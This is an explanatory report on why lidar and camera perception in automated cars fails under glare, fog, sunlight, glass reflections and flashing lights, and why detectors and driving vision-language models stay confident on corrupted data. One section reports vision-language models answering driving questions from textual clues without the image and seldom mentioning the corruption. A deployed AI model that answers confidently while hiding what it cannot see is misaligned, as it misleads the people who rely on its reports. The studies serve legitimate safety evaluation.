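*VisionSIM* simulated the same model of lidar in front of a stop sign and compared the result with real measurements. Including the shape of the laser pulse, pile-up and stray light in the simulation reduced the root-mean-square distance error by about 1.53 metres. This figure combines all three effects in one laboratory scene, so it doesn't isolate blooming, but it shows that a simulator with an ideal lidar can be wrong by more than a metre around a sign.

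Another experiment confirmed that pile-up is the main obstacle to simpler corrections. Gump and colleagues adapted a method that photographers use against glare and applied it to each time bin separately. The method worked when a filter weakened the laser light by a factor of 10,000. It failed without the filter because pile-up moved the sign's echo to earlier bins while the fainter stray light stayed in place, so the two no longer matched. The filter would not work in a car because it would also push the echoes of ordinary surfaces below the noise.

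The correction has not yet been tested in outdoor traffic, where sunlight adds background noise. It needs a separate calibration for each lidar, and dust, condensation or scratches on the optics may make that calibration inaccurate. The laboratory scenes were also easier than a road because nothing moved while the researchers recorded 50 exposures of each. They kept the exposures short because the lidar's counter stops at 4,096 detections per bin in each one.

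### Ghost points behind glass

A strong reflection can also create false points when the lidar is working correctly. When a laser beam hits a window at an angle, part of it may bounce off the glass, reach a pedestrian and return the same way. The lidar calculates positions as if the light had travelled in a straight line, so it places the pedestrian behind the window, where a mirror image would appear. This false image, called a ghost, can have the shape of a complete person or car, whereas blooming puts false points around the bright object at the same distance.

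In *Ghost-FWL*, Ikeda, Hara and colleagues (2026) studied ghost points at ten sites with large glass surfaces, including office floors and building entrances. Commercial lidars normally output only finished points, so the researchers tapped their device's electronics to record the full waveform, which is the light received over time in each direction. They compared the echoes with an accurate map of each site and labelled those that matched no real surface as ghosts. They trained a neural network on these labels, and it removed about 92 percent of the ghost points in a test.

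In a separate test of 102 frames, a standard object detector mistook 67.9 percent of the ghost reflections for pedestrians when the lidar kept the three strongest echoes in each direction. After the network cleaned the data, the figure fell to 1.34 percent. The test used 239 objects near glass in clear weather, so these percentages do not measure how often a detector would report false pedestrians on an ordinary drive.

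Ghosts also caused errors in software that used lidar data to estimate the sensor's position. Over a 23.4-metre route, keeping the three strongest echoes instead of the two strongest more than doubled the average position error, from 0.72 to 1.55 metres. Removing the ghosts cut the error to 0.25 metres. In other situations, though, the third echo may be the real object. The same trade-off applies to more sensitive lidars, which detect objects further away but also pick up more of the faint light that glass reflects.

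### Sunlight as background noise

Sunlight contains light of the same wavelength as the laser. A filter in front of the lidar blocks most other wavelengths, but the sunlight that gets through triggers detections at random times. In *Transient LASSO*, Scheuble, Ramazzina and colleagues (2025) name this interference and the changed behaviour of sensors under very strong light as the main difficulties of using raw lidar measurements outdoors.

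Most of the harm is missing points. According to Guo, a lidar's maximum range depends on its signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose sunlight adds an average of 0.01 photons per pulse to each one-nanosecond bin. Over 1,000 pulses, that makes about 10 detections per bin, with a typical fluctuation of 3.2, so an echo needs about 16 extra detections to cross Guo's threshold of five times the fluctuation. With ten times as much sunlight, it needs about 50. Echoes weaken with the square of the distance, so an object that the lidar could just detect at 200 metres in the weaker light would be detectable only up to about 112 metres in the stronger light.

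Dead time shortens the range further, because a diode that has just caught a photon of sunlight can miss the echo. Wu and colleagues give the share of time in which a diode is ready as

1 / (1 + q × T)

where q is the chance that background light triggers it in one bin and T is the dead time in bins. With a dead time of 11 bins, the diode is ready 90 percent of the time in the weaker sunlight but only 49 percent in the stronger. With this loss included, the range in the example falls to about 98 metres.

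Early timing circuits were much more vulnerable to sunlight because they could register only one detection per pulse. An echo from 60 metres away takes 400 nanoseconds to return, and even in the weaker sunlight, a solar photon would arrive before it in about 98 percent of pulses. Newer circuits can register several detections per pulse.

Sunlight also produces false points when random detections cluster in one bin. The lidar that Ikeda, Hara and colleagues used measures 512 × 400 directions with 700 bins each, or about 143 million bins per frame. Noise should cross Guo's threshold in roughly 40 of them. With a threshold of four times the fluctuation, the number would rise to about 4,500. Both figures assume normally distributed noise, and in very weak light the noise produces somewhat more false alarms.

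Most of these false points are isolated and appear somewhere else in the next frame, so software can remove them more easily than blooming or ghosts, which stay in place from frame to frame. But a filter that deletes every isolated point may also delete the only point from a small, distant object.

Adding up more pulses reduces both kinds of error. As Ikeda and colleagues explain, real echoes arrive at the same time after every pulse, while sunlight does not. To label their data, they summed about 50 frames from each position, which makes the signal 50 times stronger but the noise only about seven times stronger. At ten frames per second, this takes five seconds, which is too long for a moving car, and the echo of a moving object smears across many bins. *VisionSIM* reports a similar problem within a single measurement, in a simulated drive converted into single-photon lidar data. A pedestrian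 who walked across the lidar's view during the measurement caused distance errors of more than three metres and might have gone undetected.

### Fog, rain, spray and dust

Fog droplets scatter laser light. Some of it comes back to the lidar and may produce false points. Less light reaches the objects behind the droplets, so their points may go missing. How far light can travel depends on the fog's density. *Polarisation multiplexing ring-cavity fibre laser for dual-comb generation* (2025), a thesis on lasers, puts the loss at 0.2 dB per kilometre in exceptionally clear air and more than 450 dB per kilometre in fog at sea. At 450 dB per kilometre, an echo from a car 50 metres away would return about 30,000 times weaker than in clear air.

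*FogDrive* (2026), a dataset of driving scenes with simulated fog, uses the standard formula for this loss:

share of the clear-air echo that remains = e^(−2αR)

where R is the distance to the object and α measures the density of the fog. The factor 2 appears because the light crosses the fog twice. The dataset covers three levels of fog, defined by the distance at which an object's contrast falls to 5 percent of its value in clear air. From this definition, α is 3 divided by the visibility. If the fog weakens laser light as much as visible light, these shares remain:

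| Distance to the object | Light fog (visibility 165 m) | Moderate fog (100 m) | Dense fog (50 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 48% | 30% | 9% |
| 50 m | 16% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 100 m | 2.6% | 0.25% | 0.0006% |

A lidar that can just detect an object at 200 metres in clear air would detect it only up to about 63 metres in light fog, 48 in moderate fog and 31 in dense fog, with the usual weakening over distance included. In each case the lidar's range is shorter than the visibility, because its light crosses the fog twice, while visibility describes light that crosses it once. These ranges are optimistic because the calculation ignores the light that the fog sends back.

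In the simulator that *FogDrive* uses, the echo from the fog replaces the echo from an object whenever the fog's echo is stronger, and the point moves closer to the lidar. If the object's echo is stronger, the point stays in place and only its intensity drops. A dark object beyond the lidar's range leaves a gap in the point cloud, but fog that hides an object may leave a false point in front of it. That point is a complete measurement, and nothing in it shows that it came from fog.

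In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with real cars. The team, from Keio University and Sony Semiconductor Solutions, included several of the researchers who studied ghost points. They parked one to three cars 10 to 20 metres from a lidar in an outdoor car park and released artificial fog between the cars and the lidar. They recorded 7,527 frames in fog and compared the echo strengths with those from the same scene without fog.

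In the hardest recordings, the cars' echoes fell on average to less than 40 percent of their strength in clear air. The car's echo was among the three strongest in only 34.9 percent of the directions in which the laser should have hit a car, and among the two strongest in 25.5 percent. Typical lidars output two or three echoes per direction, so they would have discarded about three quarters or two thirds of the points on the cars, respectively. In recordings of medium difficulty, where 40 to 70 percent of the strength remained, the car's echo was among the three strongest in 65.8 percent of directions.

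The cars stood close to the lidar, so the share of lost points could be higher at normal following distances. But a fog machine makes dense patches, while natural fog is often more even. Patchy fog can hide one part of a car and leave the rest visible. Many simulators apply the same fog in every direction, so they don't reproduce this partial loss and don't fully test software that has to recognise objects from fragments.

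Dead time adds to the loss in fog, as it does in sunlight. If the fog in the last 1.65 metres before a car sends back an average of one photon per pulse, a diode with a dead time of 11 nanoseconds can detect the car's echo in only 37 percent of pulses. More laser power can't solve this, because it also strengthens the light from the fog.

The full waveform may still contain the car's echo after the lidar has dropped it from the point cloud. Fog usually produces a broad hump that begins near the lidar, while a solid surface produces a narrow peak. Software with access to the waveform can look for a small peak behind the hump. Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues built their dataset for this purpose and added 12,000 simulated frames for training. However, an echo weaker than the noise is lost in the waveform too.

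Rain, snow and dust reduce a lidar's range and accuracy in similar ways, and according to the laser thesis they can trigger false obstacles unless additional software filters them out. Single raindrops mostly cause scattered points, like those from sunlight. Spray behind a lorry, a dust cloud or exhaust in cold air is harder to filter, because many droplets or particles close together return a dense cluster of points about the size of a vehicle. Such a cloud resembles the artificial fog in the car park more than an even bank of natural fog. It can produce a false object on an open road while hiding a real car behind it. Spray and exhaust also move with the traffic, so a filter can't distinguish them from solid objects by motion alone.

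Some filters search the several echoes in each direction for the real object, which helps only if its echo is among them. A lidar that kept more echoes would lose fewer cars in fog, but it would also pass on more false points from glass, as the position errors in the ghost experiment showed. The best number to keep therefore depends on the weather and the surroundings.

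## Why object detectors stay confident when the data are corrupted

Clipped pixels, noisy shadows and fog echoes all reach the object detector as ordinary numbers. A pixel value of 255 may come from a white lorry or from glare, and the detector applies the same calculation to both. Confident errors can arise in that calculation or in the software that later uses the detector's boxes and scores.

### Missed objects have no score

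Detectors give no confidence score to the objects they miss, so "a miss leaves no trace at run time" (*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*). The car may continue at full speed towards an undetected pedestrian.

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) reports 18,356 simulations of automated cars crossing a junction without traffic lights. In 9,661 of them, the researchers altered the information that the perception software passed to the driving software, which treated it as correct. Deleting objects, blanking out part of the view, adding phantom objects, rotating positions and delaying the data each significantly raised the odds of a collision. Shifting objects in a straight line brought vehicles closer together but did not significantly increase collisions. The researchers inserted the errors directly and did not test real sensors,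 so the results do not show how often glare or fog would cause such errors.

Lowering the confidence cut-off recovers some missed objects, but it can also add many false ones. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* tested an existing detector, YOLOv8x, with a limit of 20 percent on the share of objects it could miss. A cut-off chosen on clear daytime images missed 28 to 36 percent of objects at night. Separate cut-offs for the night conditions brought the share back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false objects per image, too many for a car to brake for.

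The paper proposes that engineers set this price directly, by deciding how many false alarms, λ, they would accept to avoid one miss. Keeping a box that has probability p of being real avoids a miss with probability p and causes a false alarm with probability 1 − p. Keeping it is therefore worthwhile when λp is at least 1 − p, or

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

If nine false alarms are as bad as one miss, the system should keep every box with at least a 10 percent chance of being real. This rule needs accurate probabilities, which raw scores may not provide. It also can't recover an object if the detector produces no box for it at any cut-off.

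### What the score measures

In its last step, a typical detector gives each candidate box a raw number z for each class and converts it into a score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The network calculates a number, z, from features of the image such as wheels, a windscreen or a pair of legs, and converts it to a confidence score between 0 and 1. A z of 3 gives a score of 0.95, and a z of −3 gives 0.05. Training raises z where a human annotator drew a box and lowers it elsewhere, so the score measures how closely part of the image resembles the labelled examples. The formula has no separate term for exposure or the number of clipped pixels.

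In glare, this can make a detector confidently miss an object. Much of the unlabelled area in training images is sky, road and wall, which have few edges. A washed-out patch also has few edges, so the network may class it as background and score every type of object near zero. Corruption can also create features that resemble an object, as with the lidar ghosts behind glass.

In 2017, Chuan Guo and colleagues showed that modern image classifiers, which name the main object in a picture, were often more confident than their accuracy justified. In 2019, Matthias Hein and colleagues proved that a common type of network can give almost full confidence to inputs very far from its training data. Once an input is far enough away, the network's raw outputs change linearly with distance, so one class's lead can keep growing. Pixel values stop at 255, so the proof does not apply directly to a saturated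 image, but it shows that confidence does not necessarily fall when an input is unfamiliar. Also in 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested classifiers on increasingly damaged images and found that confidence that matched accuracy on clean images was not guaranteed to match it on damaged ones.

### Calibration on clean and corrupted data

According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors under changed conditions, scores often become poorly calibrated when the data differ from the training data, so boxes scored 0.8 may no longer be right about 80 percent of the time. Scores may become too high or too low, and the error may vary with the object's class and size. The survey also identifies a risk in detectors that adapt to new conditions by training on their own high-scoring boxes, because wrong boxes with high scores become training examples.

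The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts boxes into groups by score, finds the gap between the average score and the share of correct boxes in each group, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = sum over all groups of (boxes in the group / all boxes) × |share correct − average score|

The following invented example has 100 real objects in each condition and two groups of boxes, with average scores of 0.9 and 0.6:

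| Condition | Boxes scoring 0.9 | Correct | Boxes scoring 0.6 | Correct | ECE | Objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 60 | 54 | 40 | 24 | 0 | 22 |
| Glare | 60 | 42 | 40 | 18 | 0.18 | 40 |
| Night | 30 | 27 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 67 |

In glare, 70 percent of the boxes scored 0.9 are correct, a gap of 0.2, and 45 percent of the boxes scored 0.6 are correct, a gap of 0.15. The average gap, weighted by the number of boxes at each score, is the expected calibration error (ECE), which here is 0.18. At night the detector reports fewer boxes, but the fraction that are correct matches their scores exactly. Its ECE is zero even though it misses two thirds of the objects, because the ECE is calculated only from the boxes it reports.

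Real detectors can behave much like the night example. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime images only and tested them on images from another collection, recorded in fog, rain and snow and at night. Three were versions of YOLO, which finds and classifies objects in a single pass. The other two were Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them, and DETR, which uses a transformer, a type of network that relates all parts of the image to one another. The researchers measured accuracy as mean average precision, which combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct, across all cut-offs.

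| Detector | Accuracy lost at night | ECE on clear days | ECE at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 58% | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| YOLOv8m | 53% | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| YOLO11m | 54% | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 0.202 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 63% | 0.438 | 0.579 |

All three YOLO detectors were slightly better calibrated at night, even though they lost more than half of their accuracy. When YOLO11m reported a pedestrian, it was right 75 percent of the time on clear days and 74 percent at night, but the share of pedestrians it found fell from 55 percent to 36 percent. The scores alone would have given monitoring software little basis for slowing the car. The night images came from a different collection, but that probably does not explain the loss, since YOLO11m was as accurate on that collection's fog images as on the clear-day images.

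A low ECE can also hide overconfidence. The share of YOLO11m's truck reports that were correct fell from 67 to 13 percent at night, but the night images contained only 22 trucks among about 2,900 objects, so trucks had little effect on the average. Large numbers of low-scoring boxes can hide overconfidence too. If 900 boxes score 0.01 and are right 1 percent of the time, while the 100 boxes that the car would act on score 0.9 and are right only 70 percent of the time, the ECE is just 0.02.

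Faster R-CNN and DETR were poorly calibrated by day and worse at night. Unsuitable training settings may account for part of DETR's error. Mahin and colleagues used the same settings for almost everything, and DETR reached less than half of YOLO11m's accuracy even on clear days. The study did not test glare.

Engineers can correct scores after training, for example with temperature scaling, a common method that divides z by a fixed number T before calculating the score. With T = 1.5, a z of 3 gives 0.88 instead of 0.95. This correction works if boxes with a z of 3 are right 88 percent of the time on clean images, but their score stays at 0.88 even if glare reduces that share to 60 percent.

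Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, note that such corrections fail on changed data because they treat all inputs alike. Their method instead adjusts T for each candidate object, using a second network's estimate of how typical the candidate's internal features are of correctly detected objects in the training data. When they brightened the test images step by step, this estimate moved steadily away from its normal range. They report better calibration than with standard corrections, on both familiar and changed data, for a multi-camera detector and a lidar detector. Each detector used one type of sensor, so the results do not cover a fused detector with one corrupted input. The method also adjusts only candidates the detector has already formed, so it cannot recover an object that leaves no usable features.

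### Several detectors can make the same mistake

Running several detectors on the same image gives another measure of doubt, because their scores should diverge when the image is hard to interpret. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, tested this at NIST, the US standards agency, by simulating a car approaching a stop sign at 30 miles per hour. Five detectors scored the sign. The researchers set any score below 0.20 to zero, then averaged the five scores and used their standard deviation, or typical spread, as the measure of doubt. The car needed about 25.5 metres to stop, so the average had to reach 0.75 before the car came that close to the sign.

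The first set of tests covered 972 combinations of cloud, rain, fog, sun position and objects hiding the sign. Dense fog and darkness had the greatest effect on the scores and their spread. But the spread is a poor measure of uncertainty when every detector misses the sign. If all five scores are below 0.20, they all become zero, so the spread is also zero, as it would be if the detectors agreed that there was no sign.

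Something similar happened in a later clear-weather test, in which the researchers changed the sign's colour, texture and contrast. At about 32 metres, the average score fell to roughly 0.15 as the spread narrowed. In another clear-weather test, a parked ambulance hid part of the sign. The average score was close to zero at the stopping distance and exceeded 0.75 only within 14 metres.

The study measured scores and their spread but did not measure calibration. Its example with severe sun glare also used an altered sign, so it does not show how much of the failure came from the glare.

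### Flashing emergency lights

Sometimes a corrupted image does lower an object's score below the cut-off, and the detector misses the object. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied this after a series of crashes in which Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. They mounted red and blue emergency lights on a white Honda Civic and filmed it with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 seconds with them on. They then ran four widely used detectors on every frame.

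With the lights off, the four detectors scored the car above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores fluctuated, and three sometimes fell below 0.4. In one frame SSD's score was 0.03, compared with 0.98 in a frame without the lights. Recordings from six other driver-assistance devices and a smartphone also showed strong fluctuations.

The detector's confidence scores rose and fell in time with the lights. In one recording, the scores pulsed about 1.3 times a second, and a light sensor measured the same rate in the lamp. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers about 23 metres during one cycle.

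The effect varied with the lights. Feldman and colleagues tried seven flash patterns on each of two sets of lights. With the blue set, Faster R-CNN gave the car a confidence score above 0.9 in 90 percent of frames. With the red and blue set, the score fell below 0.4 in 20 percent of frames, so a system with a cut-off of 0.4 would have missed the car in those frames.

Emergency lights disrupted detection more in darkness. The researchers filmed a car with a smartphone from five metres away as daylight faded. With the emergency lights on, Faster R-CNN's lowest confidence score fell from 0.95 in bright light to 0.59 in darkness. With the lights off, scores stayed high even in the dark. The drop is consistent with automatic exposure, which makes a camera more sensitive at night, so a flashing lamp clips more pixels and produces more visible flare.

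A score that swings between 0.9 and 0.3 several times in a few seconds is a sign of trouble, but a system that passes on only the boxes above its cut-off discards that sign. Existing flare-removal software improved the pictures but did not improve detection much, and it was too slow for driving. Feldman and colleagues combined a faster flare filter with a detector retrained on images of emergency lights. For two detectors, this raised the average score for cars by 0.20 and the lowest score by 0.33.

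The experiment used publicly available detectors trained on everyday photographs. The software in a Tesla may behave differently, so the study does not establish what caused the crashes. It recorded scores and lost detections but did not test calibration.

### Pedestrians in reflective clothing

Clothing that makes pedestrians easier for drivers to notice can make them harder for automatic braking systems to detect. Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three 2023 cars for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation. At night, each car drove at 25 miles per hour towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road. The dummy wore white clothing, black clothing, or black clothing with either a reflective jacket or reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The crosswalk was unlit, lit to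 10 lux, or lit to the 20 lux that the US government recommends.

The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84 percent of trials and the Mazda CX-5 in 88 percent. The Subaru Forester hit it in only one trial, after slowing by more than 80 percent. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average speed reductions with low-beam headlights:

| Car and lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
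|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed for the reflective strips. The strips move with the limbs, which helps human drivers recognise a walking person.

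Saturation is a possible cause. Reflective strips send headlight beams back towards the car and may clip the camera's pixels, leaving bright bars with a dark body between them. But the reflective jacket should also clip pixels, and on the unlit road the CX-5 slowed more for the jacket than for black clothing. The detectors' training data may instead have included too few people in reflective strips. IIHS says the cause is unclear, and Kidd and Spivey suggest that either the sensors are inadequate or the software handles variations in pedestrians' appearance poorly.

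The tests measured braking, not the detector's confidence. A car that did not slow may have missed the dummy, detected it with a score too low to trigger the brakes, or classified it as something harmless. The tests also covered only three car models at a single speed.

### Errors that persist over time

Tracking software links detections in successive frames, estimates each object's speed and predicts where it will be next. If a detection is missing, the tracker can use the prediction to bridge a short gap, but the prediction can go wrong when the object changes speed. If the car ahead brakes at 6 metres per second squared just as glare hides it, a tracker that assumes constant speed places it 3 metres too far ahead after one second and 12 metres too far after two.

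A tracker can widen its margin of error with each frame without a detection and delete the object after a set time. Driving software that ignores this margin treats the predicted position as a measurement. Once the tracker has deleted the object, the road appears clear to the software. A pedestrian who first steps out while the image is washed out never enters the tracker's list.

In the emergency-light experiment, Feldman and colleagues combined Faster R-CNN with three common trackers on a 60-second recording, but the car still disappeared from the output in time with the flashes.

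A detector's score can also drop as a car approaches a sign, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that this could make the car stop braking too early. In one of their simulated approaches, in heavy rain and fog with a tree partly hiding the sign, the average score rose above 0.75 at about 20 metres, then fell back and did not recover for good until about 8 metres.

Lidar data can lead to a similar error. Many systems combine scans into an occupancy grid, a map that stores the probability that each small area around the car contains an object. An echo shows that the beam hit something at that distance and that the space in front of it is free. A missing echo is ambiguous because it can mean either a distant dark car or an empty road.

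If the software treats a missing echo as evidence of free space, each scan without an echo makes it more confident that the space is free. Suppose an area starts with a 50 percent chance of being occupied, and each such scan raises the odds that it is free by a factor of 1.5. After ten scans, or one second at ten scans per second, the calculated chance that the area is occupied falls below 2 percent. The calculation treats the scans as independent evidence, but a dark car weakens the echo the same way each time. Marking such areas as unknown avoids the error. However, lidar beams often return no echo on an open road even in good weather, so a car that slowed for every unknown area would slow often.

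### Driving models that use language

Some newer systems use a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and answers in words, to describe a scene or suggest what the car should do. Such a model can give a plausible answer without using the image. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on DriveBench, a benchmark with questions about clean images, images with 15 types of corruption and completely black images.

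On one set of multiple-choice questions about how nearby road users were moving, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 59.0 percent correctly with clean images and 59.5 percent with black ones. Guessing would give about 33 percent, and people who saw clean images answered 93.3 percent correctly. By contrast, the accuracy of the largest version of Qwen2-VL fell from 60.0 to 23.5 percent without images.

The models could answer from clues in the questions, such as which camera had recorded the object and where it appeared in the picture, and from general knowledge about traffic. In the original data, the correct answer to questions about the car's own movement was "going straight" 78.6 percent of the time. Xie and colleagues balanced the answers in DriveBench, but some models still chose "going ahead" whatever the picture showed.

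The models rarely mentioned the corruption unless the researchers named it in the question. When they did, some models replied that they could not tell, and GPT-4o's accuracy on dark images fell by 13 percentage points. A model may therefore leave out uncertainty that it would express if the question were worded differently. The study rated the answers but did not measure calibration.

Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, measured calibration as well, in five newer models. They simulated glare by adding a bright spot at a random position in each image. With middling values for its size and strength, the spot turns a disc about 300 pixels wide completely white and brightens the area around it. On a set of 1,117 questions about objects in street scenes, the results were:

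| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, glare | ECE, clean | ECE, glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% | 29.5% | 0.495 | 0.634 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% | 29.8% | 0.547 | 0.633 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% | 37.2% | 0.295 | 0.404 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0% | 45.1% | 0.191 | 0.219 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% | 36.4% | 0.238 | 0.220 |

Glare caused Qwen and Gemma to give many more wrong answers, apparently without making them less confident. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its expected calibration error (ECE). On that assumption, Qwen's average confidence was about 92 percent with clean images and 93 percent with glare, while its accuracy fell by more than 12 percentage points. Gemma's average confidence stayed at about 93 percent.

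Mammen and colleagues also tested whether a separate uncertainty score could distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In glare, LLaVA-OneVision's result fell from 64.7 to 52.1, on a scale where 50 is no better than chance. On another set of questions, based on French driving theory tests, glare changed every model's accuracy by one percentage point or less. Those questions rely partly on knowledge of traffic rules, so a model may need less detail from the picture.

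The simulated glare is simpler than real glare because the researchers brightened finished pictures without reproducing the extra photon noise or the changes in exposure. Even with clean images, the models answered at most half of the street-scene questions correctly. A method that strengthens the parts of the image most relevant to the question raised Qwen's accuracy in glare by about 5 percentage points on these questions but lowered LLaVA-OneVision's by about 2.

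## The case for cameras alone, with better light measurement

Some of the image damage that misleads an object detector happens after light reaches the pixel, when the camera's processor turns the measurements into a picture. A carmaker that avoids this damage may not need another kind of sensor. Tesla holds this view and relies on cameras in its automated taxis and in Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise.

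### Why Tesla relies on cameras

After Tesla gave up radar, Musk wrote that "Humans drive with eyes & biological neural nets", as quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, and concluded that cameras and artificial neural networks are the only way to a general solution. Road design lends this argument some support, because signs, lane markings and signal colours are meant for eyes, and neither radar nor lidar can tell a red lamp from a green one.

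The best new image sensors for cars are also rated for a wider range of brightness than people can see. *Neural Block-wise Auto-exposure for Single-Shot High Dynamic Range Imaging* gives the human range as between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, or 80 to 120 dB.

But people also crash in glare and fog. On a call with investors in April 2025, Musk said that automated driving had to be meaningfully safer than manual driving, and that Tesla's cameras see in fog "probably slightly better" than the average person (Rev, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025). If the cameras see only slightly better, most of the extra safety has to come from elsewhere, such as constant attention, faster reactions or lower speed.

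Tesla's second argument is the size of its fleet. Dangerous situations are rare, so a company needs many cars to record enough of them for training and testing. Tesla said in a post on X that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 206 million miles a day. At that rate, the fleet would encounter a situation that occurs once in 10 million miles about 20 times a day. A hundred test cars each driving 200 miles a day would encounter it about once every 500 days.

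This helps with glare only if someone can label the recordings. When a pedestrian's pixels have clipped, a human annotator can't see the pedestrian either, although earlier or later frames may show where the person was. A car with lidar can record the person's position at the same moment. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla how many of the training examples for the company's poor-visibility warnings contained fog, glare or dust.

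Cameras are also cheaper. Musk estimated on the call that a Tesla costs a fifth to a quarter as much as one of Waymo's taxis. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* notes that exact costs are commercially sensitive but that cameras certainly cost less than lidar. It adds that serving the American taxi market alone would take millions of vehicles.

### Why Tesla removed radar

Tesla's cars used to combine cameras with radar. In May 2021 the company announced that it would leave radar out of new cars, and it soon began switching off the radar in existing ones, according to a Washington Post investigation quoted by Electrek (2023). A notice to drivers testing FSD, reproduced by Teslarati, listed temporary limits for the camera-only software, including a top speed of 80 miles per hour for Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system.

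Musk's explanation was that "vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR", the signal-to-noise ratio. He meant that adding the radar's noisier measurements to the cameras' made the combined result worse. Simple car radars measure distance and speed well but direction poorly, so the echo from a steel bridge can look like a stationary vehicle in the lane. If the software brakes for every such echo, the car brakes on clear roads, but if it ignores radar whenever the cameras detect nothing, the radar can't help when glare blinds them.

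In August 2025, Musk extended the objection to lidar and called the problem "sensor contention". He was replying to Uber's chief executive, who had said that combining cameras, radar and lidar was probably the right solution. According to Teslarati, Musk asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" and said that the ambiguity increases risk and that Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety. Whether the ambiguity increases risk depends on how much weight the software gives each sensor.

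Musk also gave sensor contention as the reason Waymo's cars "can't drive on highways". Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel and no paying passengers.

The public evidence from Tesla's removal of radar mostly counts against using cameras alone. Several engineers warned Musk beforehand that the change would be risky, and he overruled them, according to InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*. Former employees, test drivers and safety officials told the Washington Post that crashes and near misses increased afterwards. This evidence is weak because it consists of recollections rather than a comparison of crash rates before and after the change.

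Musk's original objection also seems to have been narrower than the 2025 version, which applies to any second sensor. Electrek, which spoke to Musk around the time Tesla removed radar, reports that he was mostly frustrated with the quality of the radars then available and still believed a higher-definition radar would improve the system. InsideEVs reported that Tesla was installing a new version of the radar two years after dropping the old one, but NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes FSD as relying exclusively on cameras.

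Tesla has also given NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and has asked for all related emails, tests and safety assessments. The letter does not describe the document's contents.

### What "direct photon count" means

On the April 2025 call, Colin Langan, an analyst at Wells Fargo, asked how Tesla would deal with sun glare, fog and dust. Musk said of glare, "Actually it does not blind the camera". He said that the image signal processor washes out pictures taken towards the sun and adds noise, and that Tesla had made a breakthrough "some time ago" by bypassing the processor and using a "direct photon count". As a result, he said, its cars could drive almost straight at the sun and see in what looks like complete darkness.

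The raw values from ordinary camera pixels are proportional to the number of photons, although the pixels do not count photons one by one as the diodes in some lidars do. Musk's description fits a neural network that receives these raw values instead of a finished picture.

Processing can destroy information that the pixel recorded. Suppose a sensor gives raw values from 0 to 4,095, and the processor must produce an 8-bit picture in which a shaded road is visible. It might divide each raw value by 4 and cap the result at 255. A sunlit wall with a raw value of 1,100 and a white van with 3,800 then both become 255, and the edge between them disappears. A network that receives the raw values still has the difference. *Neural Block-wise Auto-exposure* makes the same point about highlights that look identical in a processed picture.

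Musk gave no figures for how much glare damage arises this way. The share depends on the exposure, the lens and the processor's settings, so it will vary from scene to scene.

### Experiments with raw data

Simply replacing the picture with raw data often makes detection worse. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *RAWild*, compared three inputs for the same detector: unprocessed raw data, the standard processed picture, and raw data passed through a small network trained together with the detector. That network first applies a smooth brightness curve to each colour, then makes small colour corrections that vary across the image. It chooses both from the distribution of raw values in the frame. The table shows accuracy as mean average precision, counting a box as correct if it overlaps the real object by at least half:

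| Test images | Unprocessed raw | Standard picture | Learned processing of raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight photographs, darkened by simulation | 76.7% | 83.9% | 89.1% |
| The same photographs, overexposed by simulation | 87.5% | 89.7% | 90.2% |
| Real low-light photographs | 57.1% | 58.8% | 69.1% |
| Daylight, low light, rain and fog | 23.0% | 32.4% | 36.2% |
| Driving scenes from a 24-bit sensor | 30.4% | 41.8% | 55.4% |

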